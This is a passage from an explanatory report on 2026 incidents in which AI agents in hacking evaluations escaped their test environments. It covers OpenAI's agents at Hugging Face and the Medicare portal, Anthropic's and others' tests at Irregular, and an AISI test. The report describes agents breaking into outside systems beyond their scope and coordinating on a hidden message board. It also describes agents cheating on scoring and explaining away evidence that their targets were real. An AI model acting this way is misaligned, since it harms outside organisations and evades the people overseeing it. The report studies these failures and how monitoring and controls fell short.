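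They distinguish two kinds of rule. A control detects a failure after an agent has committed it, as when a test rejects a corrupted document. An architecture makes the failure impossible, as when the system's code allows only repairs from a fixed list, so an agent cannot improvise others. By this definition a log is a control, because it only helps people find out what happened. A payment service that refuses orders above £500 is closer to an architecture, because the overspending cannot occur.

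One failure concerned the boundaries between parts of the system. Certain parts were not supposed to access others directly, and the professor initially had a crew of agents audit the code for breaches. When the code grew too large for one agent to take in, he divided the audit into zones. The audits were expensive, their results were not reliably repeatable, and breaches accumulated.

He concluded that the system had a structure but no record of it that a program could check. He wrote a catalogue with an entry for each zone, naming its files, the type of boundary and the relevant checks. Ordinary analysis programs replaced the auditing agents zone by zone. Davis and colleagues class this as architecture, though they acknowledge that some of their mechanisms combine both kinds. The label seems generous, because many of these programs catch a breach only after an agent has written it.

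A second failure led to a weaker rule. Agents kept making sensible-looking edits that broke project rules they hadn't been told about, then spent time repairing them. The professor had the system add the rules that applied to the files in question to the agent's instructions. This was meant to catch mistakes earlier, but agents can still fail to follow instructions, so the later checks remained in place.

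The rules were a large project in themselves. Tests, checks, documentation and tools came to 1.16 million lines, 2.75 times as many as the product. He applied the lessons to two later projects, which progressed faster at first but still had new kinds of failure.

The study shows that one expert could work this way, but not that it is safer than human review. It has no comparison project and does not count the faults that got through. The professor has 16 years of experience in the field, and he helped to analyse his own work. A second author independently classified ten of the incidents and largely agreed with him, which supports the labels but does not show that the rules worked. Users also reported documents that had passed the accessibility checks but lost some of their meaning, and he later wrote stricter checks.

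He could also change anything in the project without asking anyone. In a company, the engineer who notices a recurring failure may not control the tests, the permissions or the release process. Davis and colleagues expect such engineers to patch each instance locally unless the organisation gives them a way to change the shared rules. After the Kiro interruption, Amazon could make peer review a general rule because somebody had the authority to impose it.

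### A backlog that grows by ten changes a day

If a software team's reviewers can properly check 50 changes a day and its agents produce 60, the backlog grows by 10 a day. After 20 working days it holds 200 changes, and a new one waits four days for review. After 60 working days it holds 600, and the wait is 12 days. By then other changes may have altered the code around it, and the agent may have to redo the work.

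Few teams would let the backlog reach 600. The easiest way to prevent it is for reviewers to spend a sixth less time on each change, which raises their pace from 50 to 60 a day and keeps the backlog at zero. The standard of review then falls without anyone deciding to lower it, and a chart of waiting times doesn't show the drop. The figure of 50 a day is therefore meaningless unless the team first agrees on what a proper check involves.

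The table compares four remedies that keep the standard, starting from a backlog of 200.

| Remedy | Effect on the daily numbers | Working days to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agents to 40 changes a day | 40 arrive, reviewers check 50 | 20 |
| Let 20 low-risk changes a day skip human review | 40 need review, reviewers check 50 | 20 |
| Add automated checks that cut review time by a quarter | 60 arrive, reviewers check about 67 | 30 |
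| Design out a failure that causes 12 changes a day | 48 arrive, reviewers check 50 | 100 |

Slowing the agents is the simplest remedy to enforce, because the service that accepts changes can refuse new ones while too many are waiting, whatever the agents do. It is harder for the organisation, because managers have to accept a third less output. At He and colleagues' company, the official target rewarded higher output.

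Review by risk level maintains output but depends on sorting the changes correctly. The team should sort changes by what they touch, such as payments or permissions, not by how the agent describes them. If the team wrongly classes two of the 20 daily changes as low-risk, 40 risky changes will go live unread in 20 working days. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking the code that people no longer read.

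Automated checks can save reviewers less time than expected. If a test rejects 15 changes a day, the agent will usually repair and resubmit them, so reviewers still receive about 60 a day. Reviewers save time only if they stop checking what the software has already checked. This is reasonable for a test with a definite answer but riskier for an AI reviewer, which may miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code.

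Redesigning the code to prevent a failure takes longest but saves work permanently. Suppose 12 of the 60 daily changes repair the same mistake, in which agents store dates in two different formats. An engineer could make the code accept only one format, which would end both the mistake and the repairs. But if this takes ten days to build and reviewers do five fewer checks a day during that time, the backlog grows by 15 a day, from 200 to 350. This approach also works only for failures that the team has already seen and understood.

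The team should probably limit the agents' speed first, because that stops the growth the same day, and then sort changes by risk while an engineer works on the most common failure. It can raise the limit as the other measures take effect. Without any limit, faster agents would soon use up the review capacity those measures free.

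## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026: Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal

An AI company that tests how well a model can hack may launch tens of thousands of agents at once, so people cannot approve each action. It relies instead on isolated environments, automated monitoring, and staff who can interpret an alert and have the authority to stop the test. These safeguards failed twice at OpenAI in 2026. In June, one of its agents got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In July, hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

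More has been published about the July incident. On 26 August OpenAI published a long account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and a shorter one, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, three outside researchers published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

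The researchers examined how the agents behaved. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI also set the dates they covered and could remove confidential details, though the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from cuts they mark. Almost all the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew and did therefore comes from OpenAI.

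### What the July test was for

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which gives an agent software with a security flaw and scores whether it can exploit the flaw. According to OpenAI, such tests measure the most a model can do, so that the company can choose suitable safeguards before release. The test would show little if a model refused the tasks, so OpenAI ran it without the filters that keep its public products from helping with cyberattacks.

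Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with full safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that only a few staff used and that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with long tasks and to work with other agents. Choosing safeguards for release is a weaker reason to test a model that has no planned release, although the company may also have wanted to know how dangerous the prototype was.

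Other safeguards were missing besides the filters. The last column of the table is a judgement based on what each safeguard does, not something OpenAI has stated.

| Safeguard | During the July test | Did the test require its absence? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous cyber tasks | Off | Yes, because the test consists of such tasks |
| Instructions and surrounding software that steer a model to stay within bounds | OpenAI used lighter, generic instructions | Unclear; the full version might have lowered the score as well as the risk |
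| A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen | Off | Probably not, if it could tell the test's target from everything else |
| Software that reads agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble | Not running on this test | No, because reading along does not change what an agent can do |

The isolated environment and network security monitoring stayed in place. OpenAI has not said who chose these settings, or whether anyone had to approve them before the test began.

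The missing reasoning monitor is the hardest to justify, since OpenAI could have run it and still made its measurements. OpenAI says it already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not these evaluations. This suggests that nobody was responsible for closing the gap, though that can't be confirmed from the public record.

The test also contained tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and ExploitGym's developers had said that some might be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI also let some agents work far longer than its products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to start probing their surroundings. OpenAI could have let agents report that a task seemed broken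 and stop, which it is now training its models to do. Dropping all 198 tasks would have removed the hardest ones, which a test of maximum ability needs.

### Three warnings before the attack

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but in May they began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. In the first message, an agent asked for a missing file. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face.

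| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | The observation did not reach the leaders who handled the July response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the internal service as a message board | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
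| 5 July | After agents had overloaded the service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |

The on-call staff had some excuse for their advice in June. Responders may take an alarm during a hacking test as a sign that the test is working, and as far as the staff could see, the activity was inside OpenAI's own network. By 5 July they had less excuse, because the agents had taken over a service that nobody had asked them to attack.

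Staff responded promptly on 5 July, and their response was fairly standard for a compromised server. They repaired the weakness they had found and reported it the next day to JFrog, the company that makes the software. But part of the problem was the behaviour of the agents using the server, which the repair did not address. The test restarted with the same kind of agent, the same unsolved tasks and still no monitoring of the agents' reasoning. Rebuilding the service had wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. By 8 July agents had internet access again and had set up a new board.

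OpenAI reports that the existence of the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 July. But at least two groups at OpenAI already knew about the board. One team had noticed it in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June while handling a security alert. OpenAI's shorter account mentions the May team but not the June alert.

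OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The need for hindsight helps to explain why nobody predicted an attack on another company, but not why the May observation of unauthorised internet access wasn't passed on, since nobody had to foresee the attack to report the access.

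OpenAI says such behaviour does not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it can take several specialist teams. A security engineer sees a compromised server, while a researcher who studies model behaviour might see agents that have learned to cooperate without permission. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run.

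### An attack that the victim noticed first

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its code.

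Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. Many agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons the researchers could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not whose it was or which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was safe.

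An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about an attack on OpenAI itself led the company to its agents. By then, agents were breaking into more of its research systems. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the test at 17:37, the agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The next day, nine days after the attack began, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its models were probably involved, and announced this publicly a day later, on 21 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the discovery might have taken longer, although Hugging Face had found an OpenAI address in its records and might have traced the attack by itself.

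Fully stopping the prototype took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving its family of models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. Staff then found another version from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. Staff can shut down only the copies they know about, so an organisation needs an up-to-date list of where its models run.

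### Medicare and the email to a public address

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public Medicare statistics. OpenAI says it was evaluating the model, which was searching for answers, and that the model accessed no personal health records. The company found out in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, by email to a publicly listed address. These dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

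The government therefore heard about the incident 84 days after it happened. OpenAI itself found out some time in August, between 10 and 40 days before the government did. The published dates do not show whether OpenAI already knew when it released its Hugging Face reports on 26 August.

The Australian side also took time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public at least 12 days after the email, less than two weeks before a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials' emails and texts show delays in Canberra, though some delay was likely with a message sent to a general inbox.

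OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, to the hearing after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said that the company had delayed speaking to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why nobody had gone straight to ministers, he said staff thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

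Better isolation might have kept the model out of the portal in June, but it could not have made OpenAI send the email any sooner in August. Someone has to know that sending a notice is their job, and in August nobody at OpenAI seems to have had a clear rule to follow. In the terms of the earlier sections, an organisational decision is a strict precondition for notification. Even an immediate notice could not have prevented the access, because it would have come afterwards.

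Suppose, as a smaller example, that the 200-person company's purchasing agent accidentally gets into a supplier's private price list. An engineer blocks the agent's access that afternoon, which ends the technical problem at the company. But the supplier still doesn't know that outsiders can read its prices, and won't until someone decides to tell it.

OpenAI had shown in July that it could notify quickly.

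| Who needed to know | What agents did, and when | When OpenAI knew | When OpenAI told them |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, maker of the internal service's software | Exploited a flaw in it, from 26 June | 5 July | 6 July |
| Hugging Face | Broke into its systems, 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Services Australia, which operates Medicare | Opened non-public statistics, 18 June | August | 10 September |

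Security professionals have a long-established routine for reporting a software flaw to its maker, and OpenAI followed it. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, so it would have been hard for OpenAI to defend staying silent. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had no such routine to follow, and no victim had already announced an attack and begun looking for the culprit. Kwon told the hearing that the company had been trying to come up with a standard for its voluntary actions, and should probably have asked more people how to do it well.

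He also agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Hugging Face had detected its intruders, but the operator of the Medicare portal apparently had not. If an organisation does not notice a breach, the developer's notice is its only warning, and any delay gives others more time to exploit the same weakness.

Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies affected parties at once, even with partial information. The previous week, it had notified the government of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. But a single case from a time of intense public pressure is weak evidence of what the company will do when the attention fades. Kwon said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, which would make prompt notification depend less on the company's resolve.

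### More than 100 organisations

OpenAI has been searching its records back to November 2025 for activity similar to the Medicare case. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). These notices can concern anything from a minor misuse of a website to a break-in. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reported that the Hugging Face attack remained the most severe case OpenAI had found.

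In the same report, OpenAI says that in some cases its models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". In those cases the agent may not have had to defeat a barrier, because nobody had put the right one in place. They look more like the shared database at Replit than the Hugging Face attack, in which agents exploited previously unknown software flaws.

The review covers about 50 petabytes of data. Information Age reports that OpenAI uses around 7,000 specialised processors for it and spends more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI expects the work to take months. The company was already keeping these records while the agents worked. Reading them then would also have cost money, but it would have given staff a chance to intervene.

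### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gives the fullest description of the complaint. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or many people. It wants court orders that change how OpenAI works, penalties, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct.

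California alleges that OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, but IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is consistent with the 100 organisations, because one incident can affect several organisations and some incidents may have stayed inside OpenAI.

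Bonta also called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" at OpenAI that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office says the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to NPR, the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

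No court had ruled on these allegations when the press reported the filing. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. In a longer statement quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the published reports, stronger safeguards and the company's cooperation with the attorney general. The statements quoted in the press do not address the figure of 80.

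Pusateri's point somewhat weakens the claim about OpenAI's culture in particular, since other developers have also reported that their agents entered outside systems. It does less to weaken an organisational explanation in general, because several companies can share the same weak practice.

OpenAI's own account partly supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable. After 5 July the company knew that its agents could take over a system nobody had directed them to. Attacking an outside company went further than that, and nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI expected it.

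The claim about culture has less published evidence. OpenAI restarted the test two days after finding the compromise, which could equally mean that the company was in a hurry or that its engineers believed they had fixed the fault. Stronger evidence would be a record of someone asking to keep the test stopped and a manager refusing because of a deadline. Uber's culture was easier to judge because its self-driving group had no safety division. OpenAI has an internal safety advisory group and a board-level safety committee. It has said that both oversee its work, but not whether either heard about the May observation or the June alert before the restart.

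The court could find that OpenAI's public statements misled people without deciding why the agents got out. The financial penalties may matter less than the court orders. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so 80 violations would cost each defendant $200,000, less than OpenAI spends on half a day of its record review. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum.

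### Weak isolation, a model that ignored its scope, or a failure to escalate

The Hugging Face attack could be explained as bad luck that any organisation might have had, however it was managed. The agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI says it had tested, through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about.

That is a fair account of the first escape, in May. It fits July less well, because an internal team had seen unauthorised internet access about six weeks earlier. The flaws in July were new, but OpenAI's staff had good reason to doubt the environment the agents were about to use again.

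Another technical explanation is that the model ignored the limits of its task. The agents' written reasoning supports this, since many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and joined in anyway, though a few declined. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded some agents for tampering with their surroundings, and that such behaviour had become more common during the prototype's training. The model's tendencies mattered, but a plan for testing hacking skills with the filters off has to assume that the model may misbehave, because the purpose of the test is to learn what it can do. OpenAI ran the July test without the instructions and software it gives its customers, although it already had them. Its later experiments found that these could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

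Sound isolation would have prevented the attack even with poor communication among staff. Stopping the test on 27 June, or keeping it stopped after 5 July, would also have prevented that particular attack, but it would only have postponed the problem if OpenAI had later resumed with the same environment and no better monitoring. The prototype would probably have kept its habits through a pause, because its training had overlapped with the weeks when agents were using the first message board.

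Better escalation might not have led OpenAI to stop. If the May observation had reached the leaders by 5 July, they might have kept the test closed until someone understood the agents' behaviour, or they might have trusted the repairs and restarted on 7 July anyway. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how staff handled the early signals, and the outside researchers had agreed not to examine the company's response. OpenAI's admission that escalation was weak is credible because it counts against the company, but it doesn't show how much difference better escalation would have made.

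More outside investigation may not answer this either. METR has since called for independent inquiries into serious incidents of this kind, as The Decoder reported, but it gives priority to questions about the models' motives and how training produced them. In the Tempe crash inquiry, the NTSB could compare the machine with the company because it had the records of both. For OpenAI, the equivalent would include the May team's messages, the on-call notes from 27 June and the name of whoever approved the restart. California's lawsuit could reveal some of this if it reaches the stage where the parties must exchange documents.

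The cause of the Medicare delay is less open to dispute. OpenAI's own witness attributed it to what people at the company thought and decided, and nobody has offered a technical explanation.

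## Security tests that reached real organisations: Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI ran the test behind the Hugging Face attack itself, so one company was responsible for the model, the environment and the alarms. AI developers also buy tests from outside firms and give government testers access to their models. In those tests, one organisation knows the model and another knows the environment, and each can assume that the other has checked how the two interact.

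The company Irregular tests new models for several leading developers before release. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached the internet during its tests and compromised outside organisations. In September, Google confirmed a case from a May test with Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July in an environment it ran itself.

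One company's disclosure led to the next. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on 29 July, and Meta made its statement on 5 August. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test environment was connected to the internet until Anthropic searched its records.

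### Anthropic's prompt and Irregular's environment

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a piece of information hidden on another machine in a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the environment, which Irregular built and ran, had internet access. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

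Three of Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a live database with several hundred rows of data. In another, harmful software from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic ran the models without the filters and monitoring it uses for its public products, for the same reason as OpenAI in July.

Irregular had designed the scenarios. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a name for the target in one of them and did not notice that a little-known real website had the same name. Irregular usually checks for such overlaps, and now plans to repeat the check before each run because someone can register a matching name after the scenario is written.

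Irregular and Anthropic describe the models' instructions differently. Irregular says the instructions included the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network, while Anthropic says its prompt set no limits on where to look. Both can be true, because a prompt can identify the target without forbidding the model to look elsewhere. Apparently nobody wrote down the limits, and the published accounts do not establish who was supposed to.

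Anthropic lists several checks that either side could have made, starting with testing every route to the internet before the exercises began. A tester could have tried to open an outside website from inside the environment and checked that the attempt failed. This would have taken about as little effort as the purchasing agent's £501 order. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations, which is a tight schedule, but a connection test takes minutes.

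Monitoring the runs would have been harder. Irregular points out that its logs are full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary security software flags much of what the models are supposed to do. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

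Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, and six of them had reached a real organisation. A random sample of 10% of the runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample would have had a 6% chance. Testing for an open connection depends much less on luck, because the connection was open in every run of a misconfigured test, including those in which the model never used it.

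Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. The earliest dated to April, so the incidents had gone unnoticed for up to about three and a half months. The two organisations Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

On 9 September Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January and went undetected for about seven months. The July search had missed it. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent for that search, which covered only the runs it believed could have had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently, Anthropic found more runs that had had access. This suggests that it had no reliable record of which test environments were connected to the internet. It then searched about 481 million transcripts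 from many kinds of work and found no other case as serious.

### What Meta, Google and Irregular have made public

Meta blamed a misconfiguration at the AI testing firm Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* quotes Irregular telling the BBC that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that others had already disclosed. Google's case is the least documented of the four. The table sets out what each case shows about the division of work.

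| | Anthropic | Meta | Google | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined the scope | Irregular wrote the scenarios and Anthropic the prompt; neither ruled out other systems | Not public | Not public | AISI, which gave no rules for using the internet |
| Who configured the environment | Irregular | Irregular | Not public beyond Irregular's involvement | AISI |
| Who checked it | Neither side confirmed that it was sealed | Not public | Not public | AISI, relying on an older judgement of the risk |
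| Who watched the runs | Mostly automated review of a sample afterwards | Not public | Not public | AISI's general security monitoring |
| How long discovery took | Up to about three and a half months for the first three; about seven for the fourth | Not public | Not public; the test was in May and the confirmation in September | Up to three days |

Irregular's own account, a mid-August blog post that CyberScoop noted was unsigned, fills few of these gaps. It traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario" and describes the later disclosures as the same underlying issue, but Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios. Irregular may mean that all of them had the same open connection, or it may be describing only the case with the matching name, which takes up most of the post.

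Irregular also says that it waited until all relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google confirmed its case weeks later. Perhaps Irregular did not count Google's case as part of the same issue, or did not yet know about it.

The Record quoted a critic who said that nothing in the post was "falsifiable by an outside reader". This is largely fair. Irregular doesn't say how many simulations it ran, so "fewer than 1 in 10,000" could mean a handful of runs or a hundred. It may have had to withhold some details, because a contractor can't publish its customers' transcripts without their consent. Irregular suggests agreeing in advance on how to share such evidence, which would help next time.

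Using the same contractor, Irregular, exposed several developers to the same fault. It also meant that one customer's discovery could protect the others, though this depended on a customer looking for problems. Irregular warned OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic.

### The AI Security Institute's test plan

From 25 to 28 July, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It kept the agents in isolated virtual machines to protect its own systems, and none of the agents tried to break out.

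The plan did not account for agents using the internet to act against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (about 8%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions.

The 8% combines very different results across models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. Agents also picked up material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not fully independent, and the percentages are a weak guide to how often such actions would happen elsewhere.

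According to OpenAI, AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack and had named several systems as off limits. It had not given them rules for using the internet. AISI says such rules had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

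AISI says that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The original decision may have been sound, but setting no date for review was a planning fault. A rule requiring a new decision for each new model would have forced AISI to reconsider. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have applied them to this one without developing anything new.

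AISI detected the problem much faster than Anthropic had. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The staff running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. At OpenAI in June, on-call staff had also traced an alert to agents in a hacking test, but let the test continue. AISI's staff had an easier decision because they could see that the agent had approached a real project.

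Ordinary network monitoring, not built for the test, took up to three days to detect the agent. AISI says that monitoring designed to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now building it. Staff will also have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

### Dividing responsibility with a contractor

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all cited a misconfiguration at Irregular. The network settings were misconfigured, but the developers had responsibilities too. Anthropic chose to run its models without their usual safeguards, told them something about the environment that it had not verified, and held the transcripts that eventually revealed the problem. It has said that it is approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible.

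Reed and colleagues argue that neither side of an AI supply chain has both the knowledge and the control, and this applies closely here. Irregular knew how it had set up the network, while Anthropic was better placed to know how its models behave when an exercise gets difficult. They could have combined this knowledge by signing a short document before the test that recorded which systems were in scope, whether the internet was on, who would test the connection, who would read the alerts and who could stop the run. Irregular has promised a clearer process for documenting each set-up with its customers. OpenAI is reviewing how it agrees on the same matters with its testers, including when to stop a test.

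Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers should use an isolated environment that has no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, end any run that leaves its scope, and alert a person.

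One of the practices is for testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence is false, a model that finds itself online has reason to conclude that the internet it sees is part of the simulation. The first still applies when somebody has left the connection open. It would have taken no extra effort to write, but a model can disregard it, as with Replit's freeze.

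These practices still depend on the tester carrying them out under time pressure. Anthropic could enforce the daily connection test by withholding access to its model, without which the security test cannot run, until it receives that day's result. A contractor that skipped the check would then be unable to start, and nobody at Anthropic would need to remember to ask for the result.

### Would a sealed environment have been enough?

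In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It revised that view in September, writing that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now sees two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

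The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic researchers re-ran the model from points in the original transcript after making it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped taking harmful actions only when they gave it unambiguous evidence of this. In a simulated copy of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

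Even so, Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Checking that isolation was therefore the decisive step in the Irregular cases, but the people responsible at the two companies each thought it had already been settled. AISI deliberately left its environment connected to the internet, so more depended on the model's behaviour and on monitoring.

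A monitor can make the same mistake as the model it checks. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old transcripts, and the one that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the same tests. AISI's network alarm and the maintainer who rejected the agent's code did not rely on the agent's reasoning.

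### Anthropic's pauses and its rewritten pledge

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day before it identified the three incidents. External evaluations had resumed under the new practices by 31 August. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model learns by earning rewards, for several weeks. Tasks that a model can cheat at seem to encourage the recklessness that Anthropic found. Most of this training had restarted by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for manual review.

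Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This effort began in early April, more than three months before anyone found the incidents. Anthropic set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its normal work, and most had met them by early summer. The company concedes that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", which is where the failures were occurring.

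Anthropic does not describe any of these steps as a requirement of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for developing more capable models. The company had rewritten that policy in February 2026. Before then, it had pledged to pause development unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. According to Security Careers Help, a website that draws on reporting by TIME, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it considers itself the leader in AI and believes that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to be more open about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

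Anthropic's reason was that it could not make such commitments unilaterally. If one developer stops while others continue, that company falls behind and the technology arrives anyway. In August, Anthropic said that pacing the whole field requires coordination between government and industry, with ways to verify it, and that it wants such a mechanism as soon as possible.

The same website's headline describes the change as abandoning a core safety promise, and the new conditions do leave much to the company's judgement. Anthropic decides both whether it leads and whether the danger is significant, and it has a commercial interest in both answers. The duty to delay also weakens as competition grows. If every developer adopted the same clause, only the leader would have to delay, and its duty would lapse once a rival caught up.

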